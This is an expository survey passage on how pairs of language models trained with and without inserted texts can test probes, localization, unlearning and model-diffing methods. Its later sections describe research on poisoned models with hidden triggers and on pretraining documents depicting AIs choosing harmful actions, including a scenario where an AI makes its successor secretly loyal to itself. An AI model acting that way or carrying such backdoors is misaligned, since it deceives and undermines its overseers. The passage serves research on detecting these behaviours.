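The records of a twin pair show which texts went into training, but not how the finished network stores them. For methods that look inside a single model, the pair is therefore better at exposing false claims than confirming true ones. It can show when a method reports a fact the model never learned, but it can't confirm that a method has found the right neurons. The pair also provides a target for methods that try to erase a text.

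### What a probe can get wrong

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these numbers, such as a person's nationality from the activations at the end of their name. If the probe does well on people outside its own training set, the activations contain information about nationality.

Information a probe finds about a person's country may not come from the inserted text, because many names suggest a country. A probe can also memorize its training labels. Hubble's 8B models have 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so even a probe that only computes weighted sums can fit arbitrary labels for a few hundred people.

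*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists control tasks and probe complexity among the main topics in the debate over probing. In a control task, the researcher trains the probe on random labels. The model can't have encoded these labels, so any accuracy comes from the probe. Random details in inserted biographies can serve as the control for the standard model, which was not trained on them. The perturbed model was, so the researcher can also check whether the probe finds the details when they are present.

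### Four groups for testing a probe

A probe for an inserted fact should work only on the perturbed model, and only for people whose biographies were inserted into its training data. To test this, a researcher trains one probe on each twin, using the same labels and the same people from this group, then measures accuracy on others in the group and on people whose biographies were not inserted.

Each twin needs its own probe because the models' activations diverge during training, even when they share a seed. A probe trained on the perturbed model could fail on the standard model just because their activations differ, and this failure would look like a real negative result.

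The accuracies below are invented, for one fact that a name gives away and one that it doesn't.

| Invented probe accuracy | Inserted people | Zero-copy people |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, standard model | 55% | 55% |
| Nationality, perturbed model | 95% | 60% |
| Birth month, standard model | 8% | 8% |
| Birth month, perturbed model | 50% | 8% |

The difference-in-differences is 35 points for nationality and 42 for birth month, even though the perturbed model scores far higher on the inserted people's nationalities than on their birth months. Most of the nationality score was available without the biographies, and 5 points of it are spillover.

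A nationality probe can score 55 percent on the standard model without being faulty. The same score for birth month would mean that something had gone wrong, perhaps because the same people appeared in the probe's training and test sets. A probe should therefore be required to fail on the standard model only if it tests facts that nobody could guess.

### Which facts to probe for

The way Wei and colleagues generated the synthetic biographies determines which details make good tests.

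| Detail | Can the name give it away? | Suitability for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Often | Needs both controls, and the United States is the most common answer |
| Birthplace, university | Partly, through nationality | Many possible answers, with few people for each |
| Occupation | No | Answers recur across people, but the models recalled them poorly |
| Birth month | No | Twelve answers, so chance is about 8% |
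| First character of the identifier | No | Sixteen answers, so chance is about 6% |

A whole identifier is a poor target because a classifier needs several examples of each answer, and no two people share an identifier. Predicting only the first character avoids this problem, but the model might store identifiers in a form that doesn't expose single characters. For birth month, the standard error at chance is nearly 3 points with 100 test people, so a score of 12 percent would be hard to distinguish from the chance rate of about 8 percent.

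A prompt can also make a test invalid by containing the answer. Wei and colleagues released evaluation prompts that give a name alone, a name and nationality, or the whole biography up to the missing detail. A nationality probe must use the name alone, because the other two prompts include the nationality.

Identifiers cause the opposite problem. The perturbed models couldn't recall them from a name alone, so a probe that reads activations at the name might find nothing even though the model has memorized the text. Running the behavioral test first, with the same prompt, shows what to expect from the probe. If the probe then beats the behavioral test and both controls are at chance, it has probably found knowledge that the model doesn't express.

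The same four groups can test methods that don't need a trained classifier. One is the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activations through the model's output matrix to see which token they favor. Wei and colleagues gave Hubble's models separate matrices for input and output tokens partly to support the logit lens. Because the lens isn't trained, it can't memorize answers, but clues in the names remain a problem.

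Feature dictionaries break activations into thousands of components, each ideally standing for one thing. A component that responds to "Dora Sloan", one of Hubble's fictional people, may respond only to the spelling of her name, which the standard model can also represent. Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds as a problem with sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for building these dictionaries. If a component appears only in the perturbed model's dictionary, the researcher should train several dictionaries on each twin before attributing the component to the inserted text.

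Wei and colleagues didn't train probes or feature dictionaries on Hubble, so the four-group test is a proposed use of their models. If a probe passes the test, the fact is available in the activations, but the model may not use it, and the test doesn't identify which weights supplied it.

### Testing localization without an answer key

Localization methods are meant to identify the neurons or layers responsible for a memorized text. The experimenter doesn't know which ones actually are, and can't find out by comparing the twins' weights, because nearly all the weights differ.

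Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used two benchmarks to address the lack of ground truth about where a model stores a memorized text. One forces a text into known weights and checks whether a method finds them. The other deletes the neurons that a method identifies and checks what the model forgets.

Both work on feed-forward layers, the part of each layer that earlier research had linked to stored knowledge. Each neuron there has a strength h, which depends on the input, and a fixed list of weights v:

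layer output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Switching a neuron off means setting its h to zero, which removes its contribution.

### Placing a text in known neurons

For the INJ benchmark, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was older. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly picked a small share of the neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' v lists on the sentence. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.05 nats, which means the model typically gave each correct token a probability of at least 95 percent.

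A localization method then names a fixed percentage of the neurons in each layer, and its score is

recall = injected neurons that the method named / all injected neurons

If the method identifies 60 of 100 injected neurons, its recall is 0.6. Picking 1 percent of neurons at random would give a recall of about 0.01.

The answer key for INJ lists the weights that were changed, and Chang and colleagues treat those as the only ones responsible for the new sentence. But the changed neurons affect the output through the rest of the network, so an unchanged neuron that responds to the word "variant" could be essential for producing the sentence. The benchmark would count a method as wrong for selecting that neuron. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't confine a text to a randomly chosen set of neurons, so a method could do well on INJ and badly on a text learned in the usual way.

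### Deleting the neurons a method names

The DEL benchmark uses texts that models memorized during ordinary pretraining. A method selects a set of neurons for one text, and the researcher switches them off and prompts the model with the start of the text. If the method selected the right neurons, the model should no longer reproduce that text but should still reproduce the other memorized ones. Chang and colleagues measured the share of tokens the model still predicted correctly and the number of edits needed to turn its continuation into the original.

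Of five methods compared on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, the best was Hard Concrete, which was adapted from research on pruning networks. Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons it identified in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7 percent of the target sequence's memorized tokens. However, every method also damaged the model's recall of other memorized texts, so the neurons were not specific to one sequence.

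The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. This suggests that they measure something in common, but if a model stops reciting a passage when some neurons are switched off, that doesn't prove those neurons stored it. Switching off neurons that the model needs for all English text would have the same effect. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that whether a fact can be successfully edited at some location is unrelated to whether localization methods point there.

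*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested methods for removing memorized material from small models, including the localization approach of Chang and colleagues. Most of the earlier methods it tested involved a tradeoff between speed and effectiveness.

### Building the location into training

A more demanding way to obtain an answer key is to decide during training where the model may store memorized text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reserves a set of neurons for this. The method assigns some of them to each sequence, turning them on whenever the model trains on that sequence and off when it trains on others. These neurons accumulate the information specific to that sequence, so switching them off after training removes it.

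Ghosal and colleagues developed this method because removing memorized text after ordinary training had worked poorly. In controlled experiments, they found that memorized text resembling natural language becomes entangled with general language ability. They write on their project page that standard training may spread memorization arbitrarily across the model. If so, there may be no short list of neurons for a given passage, and a localization method shouldn't lose points for failing to find one.

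A model with sinks could test localization methods more realistically than INJ, because the model learns the text during training. The researcher would hide which neurons were assigned to the text and check whether the method finds them. They would first need to switch off the assigned neurons and confirm that the model can no longer reproduce the text, since shared neurons could also have stored some of it. The results would apply only to models trained with sinks, so they wouldn't show where an ordinary model such as Hubble stores its texts.

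### Tracing where a model learns a text

Instead of searching the finished model, a researcher can measure which weights reduced the loss on a text as training went on. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, do this for Pythia. They split the change in a text's loss at each step into contributions from individual training examples and layers. For one contribution,

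change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the text's loss changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine between the update and the direction in weight space that lowers the text's loss fastest, so a positive value means the update helps.

For each model, Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 sequences, split by whether the final model had memorized them and whether they were frequent or rare in the data. In the 1B model, updates from a memorized sequence were better aligned with predicting that sequence than updates from an unmemorized one. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones. The lower layers were the most involved. When they intervened on a small set of influential weights, mostly in lower layers, the final model lost its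 memorization.

This is evidence about where learning happened in Pythia, but Eichin and colleagues grouped sequences by whether the model ended up memorizing them, not at random, so the memorized ones may have been easier or more typical to begin with. Hubble's random copy counts would avoid this problem. Pythia's checkpoints also lack optimizer states, so Eichin and colleagues had to simulate updates and leave out one term. Wei and colleagues released Hubble's original training checkpoints so that others could continue training, and these may allow a more complete calculation.

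Eichin and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. When they repeated this test on an existing list of memorized sequences, between 10 and 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between hardware setups. This problem affects any deletion test, so such tests should measure the loss as well as exact recitation, and should run both versions of the model on the same machine.

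### What the standard model adds to a deletion test

Chang and colleagues had no model trained without the memorized text, so they couldn't tell how far the loss should rise after a deletion. In a twin pair, the standard model's loss provides that target. Suppose an inserted passage has a loss of 0.4 nats in the perturbed model and 3.0 in the standard model. Switching off the neurons that a method identifies should raise the perturbed model's loss to about 3.0 without changing its loss on other inserted texts. A loss of 7 nats would mean that the deletion had made the model worse at the passage than a model that never saw it.

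The standard model can also reveal false positives. The methods in Chang and colleagues' comparison always select the requested percentage of neurons, even for a text the model has never seen, so the researcher has to run the method on both twins and compare the effects of deleting the selected neurons. If the deletions raise the passage's loss by similar amounts in both, the method is probably finding neurons that help with the passage's ordinary language.

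Another check is to switch off the same-numbered neurons in both models. This works only if neuron 500 in one twin does roughly the same job as neuron 500 in the other, which requires shared starting weights. It isn't safe to assume that the neurons in the Hubble models match in this way without comparing their activations.

All these checks are behavioral. If two methods named different neurons and passed equally well, we couldn't tell which list shows where the model stores the text. Both lists may be partly right if the model stores the text redundantly. Wei and colleagues suggest using Hubble's random details to study whether knowledge is stored in particular weights, but they leave this to future work.

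### Swapping parts between the twins

A swap could test a location more directly. The researcher copies one part of the perturbed model into the standard model and checks whether the standard model now knows the inserted fact. The reverse swap shows whether the perturbed model loses it. The first result can be expressed as a share of the original gap:

recovery = [score of the standard model with the part swapped in − score of the standard model] / [score of the perturbed model − score of the standard model]

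A recovery of 1 means the part carried the whole effect, and 0 means it carried none. The part can be a set of weights, such as one feed-forward layer, or the activations at one layer and token, recorded while both models process the same prompt.

Swapping activations between the twins shows where information about the fact is present, while swapping weights comes closer to showing which weights produce it. Activations near the end of the network contain almost everything the model needs for its answer, so copying them from one twin to the other will nearly always transfer the fact, wherever the model stored it.

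Weight swaps have a serious confound, because each layer has adapted to the layers around it. A layer from a model with a different seed would receive signals arranged in an unfamiliar order and produce nonsense. Even with a shared seed, a swapped-in layer could damage the model enough to hide a fact the layer carries. In the reverse swap, the same damage could erase the fact from the perturbed model and make the replaced layer look essential when it isn't.

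The control is a third model, trained with a different text in the same place. Swapping in its layer causes similar damage but can't transfer the fact. Hubble has no such model for a single text, and its twins differ by hundreds of thousands of insertions, so a swapped layer would transfer information from many texts. Scoring texts with zero inserted copies would reveal general damage but not whether the layer is specific to one passage.

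Redundancy is harder to deal with because when two layers each hold enough to produce the fact, removing only one has no effect. Testing layers one at a time would then suggest that neither matters. If the fact needs both layers, copying only one into the standard model also has no effect. Swapping groups of layers helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of layers.

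Speck and Shepard's checkpoints at step 249 would suit a first attempt at swapping layers between twins. The models trained on the two prose passages had measurably learned them, but their weights had barely diverged, so their layers should still fit together. The effects of swapping individual layers should also nearly add up to the full effect of about 0.04 nats. If they didn't, the test itself would be suspect. By the end of training, the layers fit together less well and the learning was no longer detectable.

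This is only a proposal. Wei and colleagues didn't swap parts between Hubble's twins. Speck and Shepard blended all the weights of two models at once, so they could measure whether the models were compatible but not where either had stored its passage.

### Hubble's unlearning benchmark

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain texts. Some earlier benchmarks briefly trained a finished model on the texts, then tested whether a method could remove them. Wei and colleagues instead test removal of texts that the model learned during pretraining. Each target text appears the same number of times in the training data, so differences in repetition can't make some harder to remove than others.

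They used the 8B perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. For text, they used passages from unpopular Gutenberg books and the synthetic biographies, and made three sets of each.

| Set | Contents | Score after ideal unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | Half of the texts with 256 copies | The standard model's |
| Keep | The other half of those texts | The perturbed model's, unchanged |
| Unseen | Zero-copy texts | The perturbed model's, unchanged |

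The task is difficult because the keep set matches the unlearn set in style, source and number of copies, so a method can't succeed by making the model worse at biographies in general or at everything it saw 256 times. The score for book passages is the log-likelihood per token. For biographies, it is how often the model picks the correct missing detail from a list, given all the text before that detail.

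An unlearning method usually trains on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. In the main experiment, the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that stands in for general knowledge. In a second version, the keep set replaced WikiText.

### RMU, RR and SatImp on Hubble

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget texts toward a random direction and keeps its activations on the retain texts close to their original values. Representation Rerouting (RR) trains small add-on matrices so that activations on the forget texts no longer point in their original direction. Saturation-Importance (SatImp) directly raises the loss on the forget texts, weighting each token according to how well the model still predicts it and how much it matters.

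Wei and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each method.

| Method | What it changes | Combinations of settings |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 54 |
| RR | Add-on matrices, aimed at activations in layers 10 and 20 | 8 |
| SatImp | All weights | 18 |

None of the methods reached the target. All moved the model toward the standard model on the unlearn set, so they removed something, but they also lowered its scores on the keep and unseen sets. SatImp did best overall and produced more models close to the target than the others.

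Using the keep set as the retain set didn't solve the problem. The general pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did worse. This is surprising, because the methods were then training on the texts they were supposed to preserve.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the methods erase knowledge of the whole type of text rather than of the selected examples. The damage to the keep set is consistent with this conclusion, but it would also occur if the methods weakened all strongly memorized text. The lower scores on unseen texts are evidence of broader harm, because the model had no memory of those texts.

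The ranking of the methods is less certain than their overall failure. RR was tried with only eight combinations of settings, so a better one may have been missed. The sets are fairly small. If a pool has 100 texts with 256 copies, the unlearn and keep sets have 50 each, and an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. The results come from a single perturbed model and only from texts with 256 copies. A text with 16 copies might be easier to remove because the memory is weaker, or harder to remove without side effects because less distinguishes it from ordinary text.

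*SHRED* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that doesn't need a retain set and tests it on Hubble's biographies and book passages, along with three other benchmarks. Dropping the retain set removes one arbitrary choice, but judging whether the method is precise still requires the keep set.

### Choosing the right target for forgetting

*SHRED* describes the reference model in Hubble, which is the standard model, as one retrained without the unlearn set. This is true, but the standard model was also trained without the keep set or any other inserted text. The exact reference would be a third model, trained on the same data as the perturbed model except for the unlearn set.

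The difference matters most for biographies, because of the spillover among them. Matching the standard model would mean forgetting slightly too much, but the zero-copy texts allow a correction:

target on the unlearn set ≈ standard model's score on the unlearn set + (perturbed model's score on unseen texts − standard model's score on unseen texts)

Suppose the standard model scores −2.0 nats per token on both sets and the perturbed model scores −1.7 on unseen biographies. The target is then −1.7, which is slightly too high because some of the 0.3-nat spillover came from the biographies the model is supposed to forget.

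Unlearning also fails if it makes a biography much less probable than it would be under a model never trained on it, because the unusually low probability suggests that someone tried to remove the biography. A score based only on higher loss on the forget texts would count this as success.

### Whether the text is really gone

A model can match the target on one test and still contain the information. The prompt in the main biography test includes everything before the missing detail, so a method might stop the model from recalling the detail after that prompt but not in other contexts. Also testing the name-only prompts and measuring the loss on whole biographies would catch some of these cases.

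Retraining would be a stronger test. The researcher could briefly train the unlearned model and the standard model on half of the forgotten biographies, then prompt both for the identifiers in the other half. The standard model cannot produce random identifiers that were not in its training data. If the unlearned model starts producing them, they were still in its weights and the unlearning method had only suppressed them.

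A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a different prompt or longer training might still recover the identifiers. Another check that takes little compute would be to add random noise to the weights, as Duan and colleagues did to recover latent memories. Wei and colleagues' benchmark includes neither test, so even a method that reached its target would have shown only that the model behaves, on the chosen prompts, as if it had forgotten.

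## Scoring methods that compare two models

Model diffing looks for internal differences between two models. In Barez and colleagues' definition, a difference can be something only one model has, such as a feature (a pattern of activations that represents one thing), or a feature that both have but use differently. Twin runs provide a known answer for scoring these methods, because the experimenter knows which documents only one model trained on.

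Twins are also a hard test for diffing methods. Most diffing studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on narrower data. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers expect it to change only a few things. Twins trained from scratch end up differing throughout, so a diffing method has to separate the effects of the inserted documents from all the other differences.

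### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a single feature dictionary trained on both models at once, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), which they presented as preliminary work. Training one dictionary on both models makes their features directly comparable, which is an advantage over training a separate dictionary on each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this as its reason for using crosscoders on checkpoints from a pretraining run.

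Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used the following procedure:

1. Run the same text through both models and record each one's activations at a middle layer.
2. Use a separate encoder for each model to turn its activations into a score for every feature. Average the two models' scores, keep the highest (about 200 per token) and set the rest to zero.
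3. Use a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activations from the shared scores.
4. Train the encoders and decoders until both reconstructions are as accurate as possible.
5. Check which features matter much more to one model's reconstruction than to the other's.
6. Read the texts that activate those features, then amplify each feature and see how the model's output changes.

If f₁, f₂ and so on are the shared scores, the reconstructions are

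model A's activations ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

model B's activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

where each a and b is a list of numbers that the crosscoder learns. Step 5 compares their lengths:

relative norm of feature i = length of aᵢ / (length of aᵢ + length of bᵢ)

A value near 0.5 means the two models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

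Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations and a dictionary of 131,072 features. The features specific to Qwen included one for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and those specific to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying these two features changed the models' answers in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the features affect behavior. But nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen, so the comparison can't measure how many of them the method missed.

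### Features that only seem exclusive

An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one model's. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their decoder vectors for Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those for Llama.

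To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and prevented the other model from using them. They tested the change on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The modified crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, but it generally also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts labeled exclusive, and others matched no concept at all.

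Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is riskier for twins, because the reserved features get filled whether or not the models differ in any interesting way. Even two models trained on exactly the same text would get a list of supposedly exclusive features.

Real exclusive features can also be hard to use. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things. Such a feature would be difficult to match to an inserted document.

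Barez and colleagues describe another source of false alarms. During training, a model can change how it represents a concept without gaining or losing the concept, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish this from learning something new. They recommend treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. The artificial test was easy in this respect because one fixed transformation related all of the first model's concepts to the second's. In twins, each feature may have drifted differently.

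Simpler comparisons can miss the content of the inserted documents. Speck and Shepard used centered kernel alignment to measure how similar each perturbed model's activations were to its standard model's at each layer. They could not detect a difference at any layer between the models trained on the true story, the false story and the random characters.

### A blind test

A twin pair makes it possible to count a diffing method's hits and false alarms. The procedure below is a proposal.

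The experimenter picks 20 topics, inserts documents about a random 10 of them into the perturbed model's training data, and keeps the other 10 as decoys. An auditor, either a person or a program, gets both models without knowing which is which or what the topics are. The auditor uses the diffing method to write a fixed number of claims about what was inserted. A judge matches the claims to the 20 topics without knowing which ones were inserted. The auditor also examines a control pair, in which neither model trained on any of the documents.

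| Invented results | Twin pair | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 20 | 20 |
| Inserted topics named, out of 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Decoy topics named, out of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims that match no topic | 13 | 18 |

The method in this example found six inserted topics and only one decoy, so it works. But 14 of its 20 claims about the twin pair were wrong, and an auditor without the answer key couldn't tell which ones to believe. The method also produced a full list of claims about the control pair, where there was nothing to find.

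The judge needs rules for partly correct claims. "One model saw more biographies" and "one model saw a biography of Dora Sloan, born in Phoenix" could both be correct for Hubble, but the second is much harder to guess. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) grades free-text claims about fine-tuned models from 1 to 5 according to how many have support, without penalizing omissions. An auditor could get the top score on such a scale with a single safe claim, so reports should always give the score alongside the share of inserted topics the auditor found.

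The crosscoder's training text also matters, because the crosscoder can hardly learn a feature for a text it never processes. Suppose someone trains it on 100 million tokens sampled from Hubble's 100-billion-token perturbed corpus. The sample covers a thousandth of the corpus, so a biography with 16 copies has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in it. With 256 copies, the chance is still only about 23 percent.

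Adding the inserted texts to the sample would solve this problem but reveal the answer. The experimenter can avoid revealing it by adding equal numbers of inserted and zero-copy texts. But the auditor would then have a list of candidates and could check which ones the perturbed model predicts better than the standard model does. A crosscoder is worth using only if it does better than this comparison.

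Another baseline needs no access to the models' internals. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kempf and colleagues, in which a language model reads many pairs of responses to the same prompts and suggests how the two models differ. On many measures, it matched a method based on feature dictionaries.

### Choosing the control pair

The control pair should resemble the twin pair in everything except the inserted content. If the twins share a seed and the control models don't, the control models will differ more from each other, and the method will look worse than it is.

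Researchers can choose the two models as they do for the noise floor. Two standard models work unless they would be identical, in which case one needs neutral text inserted. If the auditor has to say which model was trained on which text, researchers can use two models with different texts inserted in the same places.

Training runs that share a seed may still produce different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes three 1-billion-parameter models trained from the same starting weights, with the same seed, code and settings. The researchers expected to see a difference by step 10, but the models already differed at step 1. By step 100, the relative distance between their weights was about 2 percent, whether or not the runs shared a machine. The researchers suspect the cause is a routine that adds numbers in a varying order.

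At the end of training, the weights of a same-seed run had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the original's, compared with 0.0004 for models with different seeds. Diffing methods that subtract one model's activations from the other's may therefore be unreliable even for twins that share a seed.

The paper's title points to a complication in counting false alarms. If identically trained models are vulnerable to different jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), a diffing method could find a real difference that the inserted text didn't cause. A claim based on that difference would correctly describe how the models differ but would be wrong about what was inserted. The judge should record such claims separately if testing the models can confirm them.

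Published models can serve as controls, but their labels may be wrong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the 160-million-parameter models in PolyPythias, a set of runs with varied seeds. Some rows of a model's embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for each token, don't match any token in the training data. Training only shrinks those rows, so they can still be used to identify the starting weights after training.

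One group of models was supposed to have the same data order as the original Pythia model but different starting weights. The check showed that they had the original's starting weights too, so they were reruns of it. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order. In another group, the data orders didn't match their labels. The models labeled as differing from the original in both data order and starting weights did have different starting weights, so they are the safer choice for a control pair.

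The same check might settle whether Hubble's twins share their starting weights, if their embedding matrices also have unused rows.

### A multiple-choice version with Hubble

Hubble's three single-domain models would suit a simpler test. One received only copyright texts, one only private data and one only test sets. Wei and colleagues didn't use them to test diffing, so the test described next is also a proposal.

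The auditor would compare each of the three models with the standard 1B model and say which kind of text it received. Guessing would match all three models to their labels one time in six, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence. Adding the full perturbed model, with the label "all three", lowers the chance of guessing every label correctly to one in 24.

Many of the test sets consist of multiple-choice questions, so a method could correctly identify the model trained on them from how it handles the format, without finding anything the model learned from the questions. The answer key is also public, so an auditor who has read about Hubble, or a language model trained on the paper, would know the possible answers. Because Hubble has only one model of each kind, repeating the test with ten auditors wouldn't show whether the method works on other models.

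### Alignment pretraining

Inserted documents can also change how a model tends to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems that behave badly makes a model behave badly. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data.

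One of the four models trained on unfiltered text. Another trained on the same text with most documents about AI removed, which cut about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which added about 1 percent more tokens. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems choosing good ones.

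Each model then chose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, but none of those in the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives results after further training as an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

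| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that harmful examples make a model worse is much weaker, with an increase of 6 points on the article questions and no increase on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues give standard errors of 1 to 2 points, but these reflect only variation between eight versions of the prompt. They couldn't afford to repeat the runs with other seeds, and they reshuffled the data for the models that received synthetic documents throughout training. Seed variation or the reshuffling could explain a 6-point difference, but probably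 not the drop from 45 to 9 percent with the good examples.

The models therefore differ in more than the added documents. The model with good examples also scored 11 points lower than the unfiltered one on two of seven ability tests after assistant training, and Tice and colleagues say the reshuffling may have contributed to such changes. A diffing method might find the lower ability and miss the documents about AI.

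The last column of the table shows that, after assistant training, the model that had been trained on harmful examples chose harmful actions less often than the unfiltered one. An auditor who called it the safer of the two would be right about its behavior on this test but might draw the wrong conclusion about its training data. A blind test therefore needs separate scores for the auditor's claims about the documents and about the behavior.

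The models that received the synthetic documents late make a better pair for diffing. Tice and colleagues took the finished unfiltered model and trained it on another 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half repeated from earlier training. The model trained on harmful examples chose the harmful action on 73.5 percent of the article questions, and the model trained on good examples did so on 0.9 percent. The two models share all their training before the last billion tokens, so comparing them is closer to a fine-tuning comparison than to comparing twins trained from scratch. This makes the test easier, but a method that fails on this pair is unlikely to succeed on the others.

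Tice and colleagues released the models partly for this kind of research, but they left model diffing to future work and didn't score any interpretability method on the models.

### Deep Ignorance

In other pairs, one model lacks a capability because researchers removed documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted open models that have little knowledge of dangerous biology and can't easily be taught it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different data filters.

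The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the last. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the last stage to keep harmless documents that contained the terms, and removed only about 5 percent of documents in that stage. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them that knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards applied after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

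That resistance makes the filtered models useful for testing diffing. An unlearned model may still have the knowledge in its weights, but there is much better evidence that the filtered models never had it. A diffing method should therefore find features for this kind of biology that only the unfiltered model has.

The answer key is less precise than Hubble's. A keyword filter removes many harmless documents, so a method that reports a difference in ordinary medical knowledge could be right. In the last stage of the weaker version, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed documents with others that contained the keywords but passed the classifier, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. All the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their data to match the unfiltered model's token count, so they saw some documents more often than it did.

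O'Brien and colleagues match the models' architecture and number of training tokens, but they don't mention a shared seed or data order in their main description of the training. They removed about one document in 12, so practically every batch differed anyway. They offer the models for research on how removing data changes a model's internal mechanisms. Their own experiments compare safeguards, but the models could also be used to compare diffing methods.

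### Poisoned models

In a poisoning experiment, researchers insert documents that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. They usually vary the number of poisoned documents, the size of the model or the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) concluded from such experiments that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as model size and the amount of clean data change.

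The answer key is very precise, since the experimenter knows both the trigger and the behavior it causes. But the behavior appears only with the trigger, so comparing the models' answers to ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal it. A crosscoder trained on ordinary text may never process the trigger, which is the same problem it has with Hubble's biographies.

Detecting a trigger in use is easier than finding it in advance. Barez and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model with a hidden trigger, in which simple probes recognized triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, even though they were fitted without the trigger or examples of the harmful behavior. Such a probe could flag the trigger when someone uses it, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have no triggered input to run the probe on.

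Anyone diffing a poisoned model should check that a clean model with the same seed and data order exists. A further control would be a model trained with the same trigger phrase in the same places, followed by ordinary text. This control would test whether the method can find what the phrase makes the model do, whereas a comparison with the clean model might reveal only that the phrase is familiar to the poisoned model.

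## What twin runs cost, and cheaper designs

A twin pair requires two pretraining runs, and many of the controls that make it trustworthy require a third or fourth. The cost depends mostly on model size and the amount of training text. Several designs are much cheaper, but each gives up a comparison that full twins provide.

### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate for a pretraining run is

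operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. This estimate leaves out smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another.

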